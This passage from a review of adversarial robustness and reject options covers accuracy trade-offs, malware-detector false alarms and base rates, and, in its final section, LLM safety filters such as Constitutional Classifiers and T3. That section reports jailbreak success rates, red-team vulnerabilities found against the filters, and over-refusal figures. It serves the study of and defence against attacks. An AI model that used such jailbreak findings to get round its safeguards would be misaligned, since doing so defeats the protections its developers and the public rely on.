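| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 99.5% | 95.5% | 87.3% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 96.1% | 75.1% | 44.8% | 14.0 points |
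| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 91.0% | 78.8% | 62.1% | 8.5 points |

The four most robust models all date from 2024. The last three use MeanSparse, so their robust accuracies may be too high, as the first AutoAttack result for CIFAR-10 was.

On CIFAR-10, the best normally trained model mislabels about 5 in 1,000 unmanipulated images, and the most robust one mislabels about 63. Some of that difference comes from the choice of network, since the best normal models use other designs. Comparing networks of the same type removes this effect but probably understates the accuracy lost to adversarial training, because some robust models had extra training images that the normal ones lacked, and for ImageNet, Bunzel used normal networks trained with an older recipe although better versions exist.

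CIFAR-100 has small photographs like those in CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes instead of ten. Clean accuracy falls much more on CIFAR-100, which suggests that an operator cannot assume the drop measured on one task will apply to another, even with the same norm and perturbation budget.

### How far data and larger networks help

Training on extra photographs raised the clean accuracy of WideResNet-70-16 by 5.8 points and its robust accuracy by 8.7. Since both rose, part of the earlier loss in accuracy must have come from a shortage of training data. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' finding that robust networks fit their training images far better than new ones.

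Network size had a different effect. In the RobustBench results that Croce and colleagues published with their software, three networks trained on the same 100 million synthetic images had these accuracies:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 87.4% | 58.5% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 87.5% | 63.4% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 88.7% | 66.1% |

Going from the smallest network to the largest added 7.6 points of robust accuracy but only 1.4 points of clean accuracy. The 2024 leader gained more clean accuracy, but it used both a larger network and three times as many synthetic images, so its result does not show how much each contributed.

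The gap has narrowed on larger photographs too. In 2019, the average robust ImageNet model in Bunzel's data was 25 points less accurate than the best normal model of that year. By 2024 the difference was just under 14 points. When Bunzel used the ranking in July 2026, its newest model was from 2024, so it gives no evidence of progress after that year.

Some gains required neither extra images nor a larger network. The boundary-guided method of 2020 uses a normally trained network to guide the robust one. On WideResNet-34-10, it reached 88.2% clean accuracy and 52.9% robust accuracy, compared with 84.9% and 53.1% for TRADES. On CIFAR-100, its clean accuracy was 13.5 points higher than that of TRADES. TRADES therefore reduced clean accuracy more than its level of robustness required.

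### Margins wider than the budget requires

In *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022) found that adversarial training widens the margin more than necessary in certain directions of attack, which they offer as an explanation for such unnecessary losses.

A one-feature example shows how this can happen. Class A has all its samples at 0, class B has most of its samples at 10 and a few at 3, and the budget is 2. Any boundary between 2 and 8 protects the samples at 0 and 10 but not those at 3, so all these boundaries have the same robust accuracy. But when there is no attack, a boundary at 2.5 labels the samples at 3 correctly, while a boundary at 5 mislabels them.

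Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's remedy, helper-based adversarial training (HAT), adds deliberately mislabelled examples to the training data. It creates each one by moving further in the attack's direction, past the attacked image, and labels the result using a normally trained network. In the example, an attack moves an A sample from 0 to 2, and the helper example, labelled B, lies at 4. This keeps the boundary below 4, which rules out most of the unnecessarily wide margins.

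The gain in practice depends on the comparison. All of these results are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Network and training data | Without HAT: clean / robust | With HAT: clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18, synthetic images | 83.5% / 56.7% | 86.9% / 57.1% |
| WideResNet-28-10, synthetic images | 87.3% / 60.7% | 88.2% / 61.0% |
| WideResNet-28-10, extra photographs | 89.5% / 62.8% | 91.3% / 62.5% |
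| ResNet-18, no extra images | 82.4% / 49.6% | 83.1% / 49.6% |

In the first three rows, different groups trained the two models, so other training details may contribute to the difference. The last row comes from a 2022 comparison by another group, who trained both TRADES and HAT three times in the same setting. HAT regained about 0.6 points without losing robustness. This improvement was larger than the variation between runs but much smaller than the loss from adversarial training, so the excessive margin that HAT removes explains only part of that loss.

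According to *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022), a larger training budget makes the problem worse because more training examples acquire an excessive margin, and the boundary cuts into areas that contain unmanipulated images of other classes.

### When the budget includes another class

A margin no wider than the perturbation budget is still too wide if the budget is too large. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) changed handwritten digits until people read them differently. A robust network may still give a changed digit its old label, which is now wrong. The researchers call this excessive invariance.

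A program searched for the training image of another class that was closest to a given test digit, allowing small rotations and shifts. It then altered the test digit to resemble that image as far as the limit on changes allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the altered digits, mixed with ordinary ones, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them chose the same new label.

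| $\ell_\infty$ budget (pixel values from 0 to 1) | Success of the program | Success by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Yang and colleagues measured the separation only between images in the dataset, so their result did not reveal this. The closest MNIST training images of different classes were 0.737 apart, which would seem to leave room for a margin of 0.3 around every image. But the space between those images contains readable digits that are missing from the dataset, and some of them lie within 0.3 of a digit from another class.

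Tramèr and colleagues then tested a defence with a mathematical guarantee. For 87% of the MNIST test images, the network was proven to give the correct label under any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 digits altered by the program within this limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it also covered alterations that should have changed the label.

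On successful alterations made with a budget of 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained with that budget never did. Networks trained with larger budgets agreed less often. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data helped, but networks trained with large budgets still did worse than the undefended one.

All the networks in this comparison had a clean accuracy of 99%, so the test did not reveal any loss of accuracy on legitimate samples. MNIST digits are centred and tidy, and few closely resemble another digit. A postal scanner, for example, might process more ambiguous handwriting and make errors that do not show up on this benchmark.

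Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which networks could withstand large changes. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is much smaller, at 8/255. They cite evidence that changes of 25/255 to CIFAR-10 images can mislead people, and warn that some defences already aimed to withstand changes of 32/255.

### Protection against other kinds of change

A margin in one norm guarantees little robustness in another. A CIFAR-10 network that withstands every change of up to 8/255 per value also withstands changes with an $\ell_2$ length of up to 1.7 if they are spread evenly across all values. But an attacker with an $\ell_2$ budget of only 0.5 can change a single value by about 128 grey levels, far more than the 8 that the margin covers. The $\ell_\infty$ margin fully covers $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ budgets only up to 8/255, or about 0.031.

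Conversely, a network that withstands every $\ell_2$ change of length 0.5 is guaranteed to withstand $\ell_\infty$ changes only up to 2.3/255. It also withstands every $\ell_1$ change of up to 0.5, because a change's $\ell_2$ length never exceeds its $\ell_1$ length. Real networks may do better than these guarantees, but a designer has to measure this with attacks in each norm. Earlier work cited by Tramèr and colleagues found that training for one kind of change can reduce robustness to others.

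Adversarial training can greatly reduce accuracy on images changed in ways outside the usual norms. Croce and colleagues tested four networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. The normally trained network labelled 74% correctly, and three networks trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks labelled 39%, 31% and 22%. Adversarial training helps on average across all the kinds of corruption in that dataset, so a single result for "natural" noise would be misleading in either direction.

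Training against several norms at once may reduce accuracy further. In the example of Tsipras and colleagues, one strong feature is right 95% of the time and 10,000 weak features each give a little information. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can reverse the weak features but not the strong one. An $\ell_1$ attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1 but can move the average of the weak ones by only 0.0002.

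| Classifier | Accuracy under the $\ell_\infty$ attack | Accuracy under the $\ell_1$ attack | Accuracy if the attacker may choose either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature only | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of the weak features | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Always the same label | 50% | 50% | 50% |

No classifier can beat 50% in the last column. Flipping the weak features of a typical class +1 input leaves a strong feature of +1 and weak features that point to −1. Flipping the strong feature of a typical class −1 input produces the same combination. The classifier cannot label both inputs correctly, although a good defence exists against each attack alone.

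Photographs may not contain such a complete conflict, and the example can't be used to predict how much accuracy a real network would lose. Training for several norms certainly takes more computation than training for one, because each step must run an attack in every norm.

### Why the margin does not enclose a class

Adversarial training controls labels only near the training images. For example, suppose that in one dimension class A is at 0, class B is at 10 and the boundary is at 5. Each training sample has a margin of 5, but an input at 1,000 still gets the label B even though it is far from both classes.

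With many features, almost all of the space lies outside the protected regions. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and a budget of 0.3 protects a box at most 0.6 wide along each pixel's dimension. Even if training succeeded on all 60,000 images and none of their boxes overlapped, the boxes would fill less than one part in $10^{169}$ of the space of possible images. Real digits also occupy a tiny part of that space, so we can't tell from the volume alone how many real digits lack protection.

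In their blind-spot study, Zhang and colleagues used a network's internal features to measure how far each test image lies from the training data, averaging its distance to the five nearest training images. They then attacked the correctly classified test images. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (a set of clothing pictures), attacks succeeded more often on images farther from the training data.

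A similar pattern held across datasets. Attacks succeeded on 6% of correctly classified Fashion-MNIST images, 10% of MNIST images and 38% of CIFAR-10 images, and training and test images differed most in CIFAR-10. But the perturbation budgets also differed (0.1, 0.3 and 8/255, respectively), so the comparison between datasets is weaker evidence than the pattern within each one.

Zhang and colleagues found stronger evidence by reducing the contrast of MNIST digits, lightening the black background and leaving the white strokes unchanged. They attacked the altered images with the usual budget of 0.3 and with a budget reduced in proportion to the contrast.

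| Background (0 is black, 1 is white) | Accuracy without an attack | Attack success, budget 0.3 | Attack success, reduced budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.2% | 9.7% | 9.7% |
| 0.1 | 98.5% | 93.7% | 82.5% |
| 0.2 | 98.5% | 99.6% | 95.5% |
| 0.3 | 98.1% | 99.95% | 99.95% |

The network recognised the greyer digits as well as the originals but lost almost all its protection against attack. A possible reason is that MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so a network can withstand changes of 0.3 by treating every pixel below roughly that value as black. A grey background would use up this tolerance before the attack begins.

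An operator who monitored only clean accuracy would not notice the loss of protection. Networks with certified defences showed very similar weaknesses, because their training also optimised the guarantee on only a limited set of images.

A simple distance check would not find the altered digits either. Zhang and colleagues compared the feature distances of original and greyer images and found the two distributions too similar to tell apart reliably. A reject option based on that distance would have to refuse many ordinary digits to exclude the vulnerable ones.

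## False alarms when attacks are rare and legitimate data change

Most of the experiments so far used test sets with many attacks, and took their legitimate samples from the same collection as the training data. A filter in daily use receives far fewer attacks, and its legitimate inputs change over time. Either difference can turn a false positive rate that looks small in a test into a problem in use.

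### Base rates

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 legitimate inputs and 100 attacks a day, and its filter catches every attack.

| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Attacks caught | Share of alarms that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 100 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 100 | 50% |

On a test set with equal numbers of attacks and legitimate inputs, 99.9% of the alarms from the filter in the middle row would be correct. Rare attacks also limit the benefit of a better detection rate. A defence that raises the detection rate from 80% to 95% and the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.2% stops 15 more attacks a day but adds 1,000 false alarms a day.

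Rates this low are hard to measure. Russu's test on PDF files containing JavaScript had about 1,570 harmless files. Even if a filter flagged none of them, its actual false positive rate could be as high as 0.19% at 95% confidence, which would mean 1,900 false alarms a day here. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) warns that even a fairly small false positive rate can lead users to ignore a malware detector's alerts.

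Rare attacks are also hard to detect when inputs are tested in batches. Zhou and colleagues ran their detector, USAD, on batches of 1,000 images with a nominal false alarm rate of 5%. It flagged 96% of the batches in which 10% of the images were attacks, but only 11% of those in which 2% were. By their analysis, keeping the same detection rate when the share of attacks halves requires roughly four times as many images, counting both the batch and the reference set.

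### Choosing a threshold from the costs

Let $p$ be the probability that an input is an attack, $M$ the cost of missing an attack and $F$ the cost of a false alarm. Flagging the input is worthwhile when $pM > (1-p)F$, or

$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

Take the filter from the malware example, whose scores have a standard deviation of 1 and average 0 for harmless inputs and 4 for malicious ones. An attack is $e^{4s-8}$ times as likely as a harmless input to produce the score $s$, but harmless inputs are 10,000 times as common. The best threshold is therefore

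$$s = 2 + \tfrac{1}{4}\ln\left(10{,}000\,\frac{F}{M}\right)$$

| Cost of a missed attack, in false alarms | Best threshold | False alarms a day | Attacks caught out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.30 | 8 | 38 |
| 100 | 3.15 | 810 | 80 |
| 1,000 | 2.58 | 5,000 | 92 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 22,800 | 98 |

A false positive rate of 1%, the usual setting in malware tests, is best for this service only if a missed attack costs about 2,700 times as much as a false alarm. For a rate of 0.1%, the required cost ratio is about 130.

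The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens to the rejected input. Suppose a missed attack counts as a loss of 1,000 units, a blocked harmless input as 10, and a check by a person as 1. Without reviewers, the service should block every input with more than about a 1% chance of being an attack. With reviewers who are always right, it should send them every input with a 0.1% to 90% chance of being an attack, and block only those above 90%. Far fewer harmless inputs are then blocked, but the reviewers receive about 5,000 inputs a day.

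Few organisations could check so many. In *DRMD*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2025) cite estimates that an average company can review 80 samples a day and that developers submit up to 10,000 apps a day to the Google Play Store. If the service sent its reviewers only the 80 highest-scoring inputs, they would find about 50 attacks and 30 harmless inputs. The service would have to block or accept everything else unchecked.

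Simpler checks can replace some of this work. *Transcending Transcend* (Barbero, Pendlebury et al., 2020) suggests asking the owner of a suspected fake account to solve a CAPTCHA when the classifier's confidence is low, and demanding proof of identity only when it is high.

### Legitimate data that leave the enclosure

An enclosure surrounds past legitimate data, so it can reject more legitimate samples when the data shift in any direction. In the earlier two-dimensional example, a circle of radius 3.35 and a sloping line each rejected 0.4% of legitimate samples. Any shift in the average increases the circle's false positives, to 1.9% if the average of one feature moves by one standard deviation in either direction. The line's false positives rise to 3.7% if the average of $x_1$ increases by that amount but fall to 0.02% if it decreases.

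Evidence on how much harmless software changes is mixed. In *Towards a Fair Comparison and Realistic Evaluation Framework of Android Malware Detectors* (2022), detectors trained on apps from 2012 to 2015 generally produced more false positives and false negatives on apps from 2016 to 2019. The researchers conclude that both harmless apps and malware had changed. Barbero and colleagues attribute most of the performance decline on their Android data to changes in malware, because their method rejected a fairly stable share of harmless apps over time.

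A more extreme case comes from *LAMDA* (2025), a dataset of over a million Android apps from 12 different years. *CITADEL* (2025) reports that an earlier detector that relied on regular retraining labelled more and more harmless apps in this dataset as malware after 2017. Its false negative rate fell to almost zero, so judged by its detection rate alone, it would have seemed to be improving.

Some studies cannot measure how many false alarms new harmless programs would cause. *LFreeDA* (2025) assumes that harmless software stays much the same, because its harmless Windows files have no dates. Its experiment therefore shows only how a detector copes with new malware.

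### Rejecting apps that no longer fit

In *Transcend*, Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues (2017) proposed detecting that a malware classifier is becoming outdated, before it makes many errors, by comparing the samples it receives in use with its training samples. They tested this on Android and Windows malware, and simulated change over time in the Android test by joining two datasets. Barbero and colleagues found that joining the datasets made the change much larger, and probably easier to detect, than in apps collected from one source over several years.

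Their successor, Transcendent, gives each prediction a credibility. This is the share of past apps with the predicted label that fit that label no better than the new app does. For a linear SVM, Transcendent measures fit by distance from the boundary. If 30 of 1,000 past apps labeled "harmless" lie at least as close to the boundary as a new app predicted to be harmless, the new app's credibility is 3%. Transcendent rejects the app if its credibility is below the threshold for the predicted class. A blind-spot sample far on the harmless side of a linear SVM's boundary would therefore have high credibility.

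Barbero and colleagues used 232,848 harmless and 26,387 malicious Android apps. They trained on apps from 2014 and tested month by month on apps from 2015 to 2018. They chose thresholds that gave the best F1 score on the apps kept while rejecting less than 15% of the calibration data. The table gives F1 averaged over the 48 months for three ways of calculating credibility.

| Source of the comparison apps | F1 without rejection | F1 on kept apps | F1 on rejected apps |
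|---|---|---|---|
| Ten parts of the training data, results pooled | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| One part set aside | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Ten parts, majority vote | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.06 |

Thresholds on the classifier's own probabilities did little, with an F1 of at most 0.53 on the apps kept.

An F1 of zero on rejected apps means only that they included no malware that the classifier had detected. F1 ignores harmless apps that were labelled correctly, so the score does not support Barbero and colleagues' conclusion that the classifier would have mislabelled every rejected app. Transcendent rejected about 26 apps a day, or some 39,000 over the four years. The whole dataset contains only 26,387 malicious apps, so at least 12,000 of the rejected apps were harmless. The F1 scores do not show how many of these the classifier had labelled correctly.

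The daily figure is well below the review capacity of 80, but the dataset has only about 140 apps a day, so Transcendent rejected nearly a fifth of them. At the same rate, a store receiving 10,000 apps a day would have to review almost 2,000. Different thresholds kept rejections below 10%, but F1 on the accepted apps then declined as the classifier aged.

### Newer tests in time order

Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, tested ten Android malware classifiers and four versions of Transcendent on apps from 2021 to 2024. Each month they retrained the ten classifiers on 50 to 400 newly labelled apps. They also let each method refuse to classify about the same number, using a threshold based on its scores from the previous six months.

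Refusing apps lowered F1 on the remaining ones for most classifiers. This happens when a classifier refuses too many apps it would have labelled correctly. Suppose it catches 80 of 100 malicious apps and raises 20 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.80. If it refuses 30 of the malicious apps it would have caught and avoids only ten errors, F1 falls to 0.77. Refusals raised F1 at every budget for all four versions of Transcendent and one other method. F1 declined over time for every method, including those retrained monthly, but the decline was mild or absent on three other datasets.

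One of the methods, CADE, rejects apps that lie far from the centre of every known class, much as a class enclosure would. Herzog and colleagues found that its errors were mostly on apps at ordinary distances from those centres. Tightening the boundary would therefore have rejected unusual apps but left most of the errors.

McFadden and colleagues trained a classifier that can refuse to label an app. Training penalizes it heavily for refusing an app it would have labelled correctly and rewards it slightly for refusing one it would have mislabelled. In most of their tests, it worked better than the standard classifiers at the same number of refusals.

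They also compared refusals with retraining, using a version of the classifier that had no built-in refusal. On apps from 2022 and 2023, its average F1 was 0.61. Refusing the 400 least certain apps a month, about 9% of the total, raised F1 on the rest to 0.75. Retraining on 400 newly labelled apps a month instead raised F1 slightly more, to 0.77, with every app still classified. Doing both raised it to 0.86.

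### A harmless change in photographs

Zhou and colleagues measured how a harmless shift in the data affects the two statistics that make up USAD. They used CIFAR-10 photographs as the reference and tested batches of 50 from CIFAR-10.1, a newer set with the same ten classes. With thresholds meant to flag 5% of unmanipulated batches, the measure of sensitivity to noise flagged 7.8% of the new batches and the measure of spread flagged 9.8%. At these rates, a service that processes a million photographs a day in 20,000 batches would get about 1,560 or 1,960 false alarms a day, depending on the statistic, instead of 1,000.

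Raising the thresholds until only 1% of the CIFAR-10.1 batches caused an alarm hardly reduced detection. Both statistics still flagged more than 99.5% of batches containing only attack images with changes of up to 4/255. However, the attacks were not designed to evade the detector, and an operator can set a threshold this way only if they already have a sample of the new harmless data.

### Detectors that update themselves

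Some detectors learn from their own decisions instead of labels. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* covers 96 test settings with images, text and documents. One kind of detector adds a fixed share of every batch to a memory of apparent outliers and treats inputs that resemble them as suspicious. When a batch contains no outliers, it adds legitimate inputs. Similar legitimate inputs then look more suspicious, so it adds more of them.

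If $\rho$ is the share of the memory that is legitimate, the expected share of wrong additions is close to $a + b\rho$. With $b$ below 1, the memory settles where

$$\rho = \frac{a}{1-b}$$

When 1% of inputs were outliers, the measured values were $a = 0.94$ and $b = 0.03$, which gives a memory made up of 97% legitimate samples, all wrongly stored. That share falls to 88% when outliers make up 5% of inputs, 74% at 10% and about 20% at 50%.

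A memory full of legitimate data does not necessarily cause more false alarms. When outliers were rare and came in bursts, this detector ended up flagging almost nothing. Its probability of scoring a random outlier above a random legitimate input also fell by an average of 16 percentage points.

The proposed remedy is a gate that compares each candidate for the memory with a fixed set of known legitimate inputs, never with the memory itself. With this gate, legitimate inputs made up at most 11% of the memory in the main experiments, and the false positive rate averaged 5.6% against a target of 10%. But the memory added almost nothing to detection. The gated detector's outlier detection rate was a median of 11 percentage points lower than that of a version without the memory that used its whole false positive allowance on the original score.

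A further test moved each outlier part of the way towards the nearest legitimate sample in feature space:

| Share of the distance moved | False positive rate | Outliers caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.8% | 61.5% |
| 25% | 4.9% | 21.6% |
| 50% | 4.5% | 4.1% |
| 75% | 4.5% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 4.5% | 0.4% |

The gate kept the memory clean throughout, but the detector stopped catching outliers as they became nearly indistinguishable from legitimate data. An operator who monitored only false positives would have seen them fall slightly.

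Self-labelling has also failed on real malware. Barbero and colleagues tested DroidEvolver, an Android detector that updates itself using its own predicted labels. Its performance was mediocre but steady for 20 months, then worsened in the last four as wrong labels led to further wrong labels. In every test period, it rejected more correct predictions than it kept.

### Recalibration and human review

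A fixed threshold can become outdated even if the detector never changes. In the self-poisoning study, thresholds set on training data for a false positive rate of 10% gave 19.4% on newer legitimate data. The study also tests a correction that needs no labels. It estimates an upper limit on the share of outliers in recent inputs and flags correspondingly fewer inputs. With a limit of 20%, for example, at least 80% of inputs are legitimate, so the correction would flag at most the top 8% of all inputs. Even if all of these were legitimate, they would make up no more than 10% of the legitimate inputs.

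Where the old threshold had clearly drifted, this correction lowered the average false positive rate to 4.2%. It caught a median of 67% of the outliers that a threshold set with labelled data would have caught. The study's theorem shows that some loss is unavoidable with unlabelled data.

People can supply the missing labels for the inputs they check. But Herzog and colleagues cite the security company Kaspersky's count of 815,735 new malicious installation packages for mobile devices in 2025. A team reviewing 80 a day would need 28 years to check them all. A monthly quota, like the one in their experiment, keeps the workload roughly steady, but the filter accepts more errors if the number of errors grows.

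Reviewing flagged inputs also reveals false alarms but not missed attacks. Reviewers would have to check accepted inputs to find those. In the service with 100 attacks among a million inputs, a random sample of 80 accepted inputs a day would contain an attack less than once in four months on average, even if the filter missed every attack.

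## Filters on language models: attacks blocked and harmless requests refused

A few users ask language models such as Claude and ChatGPT for help with weapons or cyberattacks. Developers train their models to decline, but some users get around this training with a jailbreak, a way of prompting that makes the model answer anyway. Several developers therefore add a filter, a separate classifier that screens the prompt, the answer or both. When the filter's score passes a threshold, the system withholds the answer or sends the request to a less capable model.

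These filters make the same kinds of error as a spam filter. A false positive is a harmless request that the filter blocks. A blind-spot sample is a harmful request worded so unlike the training prompts that the filter lets it through. An indistinguishable sample is a harmful request that an honest user could have typed word for word. For example, a vaccine researcher might ask the same question about growing a virus as an attacker.

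Most filters learn from examples of both harmful and harmless text. A newer design learns only the range of acceptable prompts and flags everything else, which makes it a class enclosure.

### Filters trained on harmful examples

Anthropic, which develops Claude, trains classifiers on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules about which content is harmful and which is allowed. In the original version, one classifier checked the prompt and another checked the answer as the model wrote it.

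In automated tests, Anthropic found that this filter cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, blocking about 95% of those that would otherwise have worked. The test set included new kinds of jailbreak and some designed to defeat classifiers, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). On 5,000 real conversations, the filter raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. It also added 23% to the cost of running the model.

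Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a successor that uses less compute. They first replaced the separate classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which evaluates each answer together with its prompt, because some harmful answers look benign on their own. They then added a first stage that uses little compute and passes only suspicious exchanges to the more compute-intensive classifier. OpenAI also uses two stages for biology, but its first classifier checks only whether the text is about biology.

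In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe. For each token (a word or part of a word), it computes

$$z_t = w^\top \psi_t + b$$

where $\psi_t$ contains the protected model's own internal values at that point. This is the same kind of score as the linear spam filter's, applied to different features. The model has already computed these values, so the probe costs almost nothing. Training averages the score over 16 tokens, which stops a single alarming word from triggering the filter. The probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic, and the system then blocks an exchange if a weighted average of the two stages' scores is too high. It blocks fewer than one in 100 of the exchanges that the probe escalates.

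People tested each system by trying to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
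|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Two stages with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The drop in refused harmless requests is much clearer than the gain in security. If the final system were no more secure than the oldest one, testers would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries on average, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. In about 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got the final system to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. The attacks were adaptive, since testers could change their approach whenever the filter blocked them, but testers did not have the gradients that attackers on image classifiers use.

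Successful jailbreaks can also make the model less capable. Two attacks of a kind that had defeated the older filter reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other. The difference suggests that other attacks could reduce accuracy less.

Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% of the original paper. But their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%. The final system refuses about a third less than that version and slightly more than the two intermediate ones. These rates all include correct refusals, so they are upper limits on the share of traffic that the filter blocks by mistake.

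A filter's refusal rate can be much higher in one field than its average over all traffic. If 1% of queries concerned biology or chemistry and all refusals were among them, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean that the filter refused 5% of those queries. There is some evidence that refusals cluster in this way. When Cunningham and colleagues set several classifiers to refuse 0.1% of a collection of general conversations, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the other classifiers did.

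### Enclosing the acceptable prompts

In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) introduce T3, a filter that learns only from harmless prompts. They argue that attackers have to depart from natural language to exploit a model, so a filter fitted to ordinary requests should also catch new kinds of attack.

The training set contains about 40,000 safe English prompts from three public collections. Three existing embedding models turn each prompt into a vector, usually placing texts with similar meanings close together. T3 draws a ball around each safe prompt, just large enough to reach its $k$-th nearest neighbour, and records whether a new prompt falls inside any ball and how many balls contain it. It also draws a ball around the new prompt, sized by the other prompts under test, and records whether any safe prompts fall inside and what share of them do. This gives four numbers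 for each embedding model, or 12 in total. A one-class SVM with an RBF kernel then encloses the values typical of safe prompts. A second version of T3 uses a mixture of Gaussians instead.

Samples described by twelve numbers are easier to enclose than embeddings with 1,024 coordinates. Ganguly and colleagues found that the embeddings of 10,000 safe prompts lay in a thin shell around their mean, like the legitimate samples in the example with 100 features. Plain distance from the mean ranked a toxic text as more unusual than a safe one only 73% of the time, compared with 94% for a distance that accounted for how the coordinates vary together.

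Part of a prompt's score depends on the other prompts tested with it, so the same prompt can score differently in different batches. The share of attacks in a batch may therefore affect detection, as it did for the image detector USAD.

Ganguly and colleagues set the threshold to catch 95% of the harmful texts, then measure the false positive rate, which is the share of safe prompts that the filter flags. For each test, the table shows the better of T3's two versions and the best competing filter.

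| Harmful texts | Safe prompts flagged by T3 | Safe prompts flagged by the best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive social media posts) | 2.0% | 51.7% (Perspective API) |
| Davidson (hate speech) | 3.5% | 10.7% (Perspective API) |
| Civil Comments (online comments) | 17.2% | 14.1% (Perspective API) |
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 15.8% | 66.5% (PolyGuard) |
| JailbreakBench (harmful requests) | 45.4% | 66.9% (Llama Guard 3) |
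| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 58.5% | 36.0% (Llama Guard 3) |

Ganguly and colleagues report that T3 reduces false positives 37-fold on OffensEval, but the comparison is with DuoGuard, a filter that flagged 75% of safe prompts. The reduction is 26-fold compared with Perspective API, a commercial service that scores comments for toxicity. On the Davidson data, the reduction is only threefold.

In tests with six sets of toxic posts and comments, T3 flagged 2% to 19% of safe prompts. In tests with six sets of harmful requests and jailbreaks, it flagged 16% to 81% of safe prompts. The rates probably differ because an offensive post differs from the training prompts in both form and content, whereas a harmful request can have the same form as a harmless one. A boundary tight enough to exclude many of these harmful requests would therefore also exclude many safe prompts.

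The choice of safe test prompts also limits what the good results show. These prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts, so the toxicity tests contained no harmless social media posts. A filter that flagged every social media post, harmless or not, would have done just as well.

The multilingual tests have the same problem, because the safe prompts were all in English. T3 ranked harmful prompts in 14 languages as more unusual than these safe prompts about 98% of the time, with almost no difference between languages. But a filter that flagged everything not written in English would separate harmful from safe prompts perfectly in 13 of the 14 languages. In specialised fields, T3 flagged fewer than 1% of safe prompts while catching 95% of the policy violations about computer code or human resources. The safe prompts again came from the general collections, so the test does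 not show how T3 would treat a harmless question about human resources.

The performance of filters trained on harmful examples also varies by language. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark in English and Chinese, tested 18 filters, and 17 had a higher F1 score on the Chinese prompts than on the English ones. F1 counts both missed harmful requests and refused harmless ones, so these scores do not show in which language the filters refuse more harmless requests. The two sets of prompts may also differ in difficulty.

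OR-Bench measures needless refusal using harmless prompts that look harmful. When set to catch 95% of harmful prompts, Llama Guard 3 flagged 15% of the safe ones, T3 22%, DuoGuard 44% and PolyGuard 53%. If Ganguly and colleagues took the safe prompts for this test from their own collection, as they did for the others, the rates for borderline requests could be higher. Adding a safety analysis written by another language model to each prompt raised T3's rate to 33%.

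T3 did well against a jailbreak that makes harmful requests look innocent, flagging only 4.4% of safe prompts when set to detect 95% of attacks. However, that jailbreak was not designed to evade T3, and the main experiments include no attack optimised against T3's own score. The tests of Deep Neural Rejection showed how much an attack optimised against the filter can matter. T3 and every other filter did no better than chance on pairs of answers that differed by as little as a word. Ganguly and colleagues explain that the supposedly safe answers contained a good deal of toxic text, so a boundary drawn around them included much of what it should exclude.

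T3's lowest false-alarm rate in the table, 2%, would mean 20,000 false alarms per million harmless prompts. Cunningham and colleagues' final system refuses about 500 requests per million, including any it refuses correctly. The systems guard against different harms and use different thresholds, so the comparison does not show which design is better. Still, T3's published false-alarm rates are far higher than the refusal rate of a filter in use.

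### A deliberately wide safety margin

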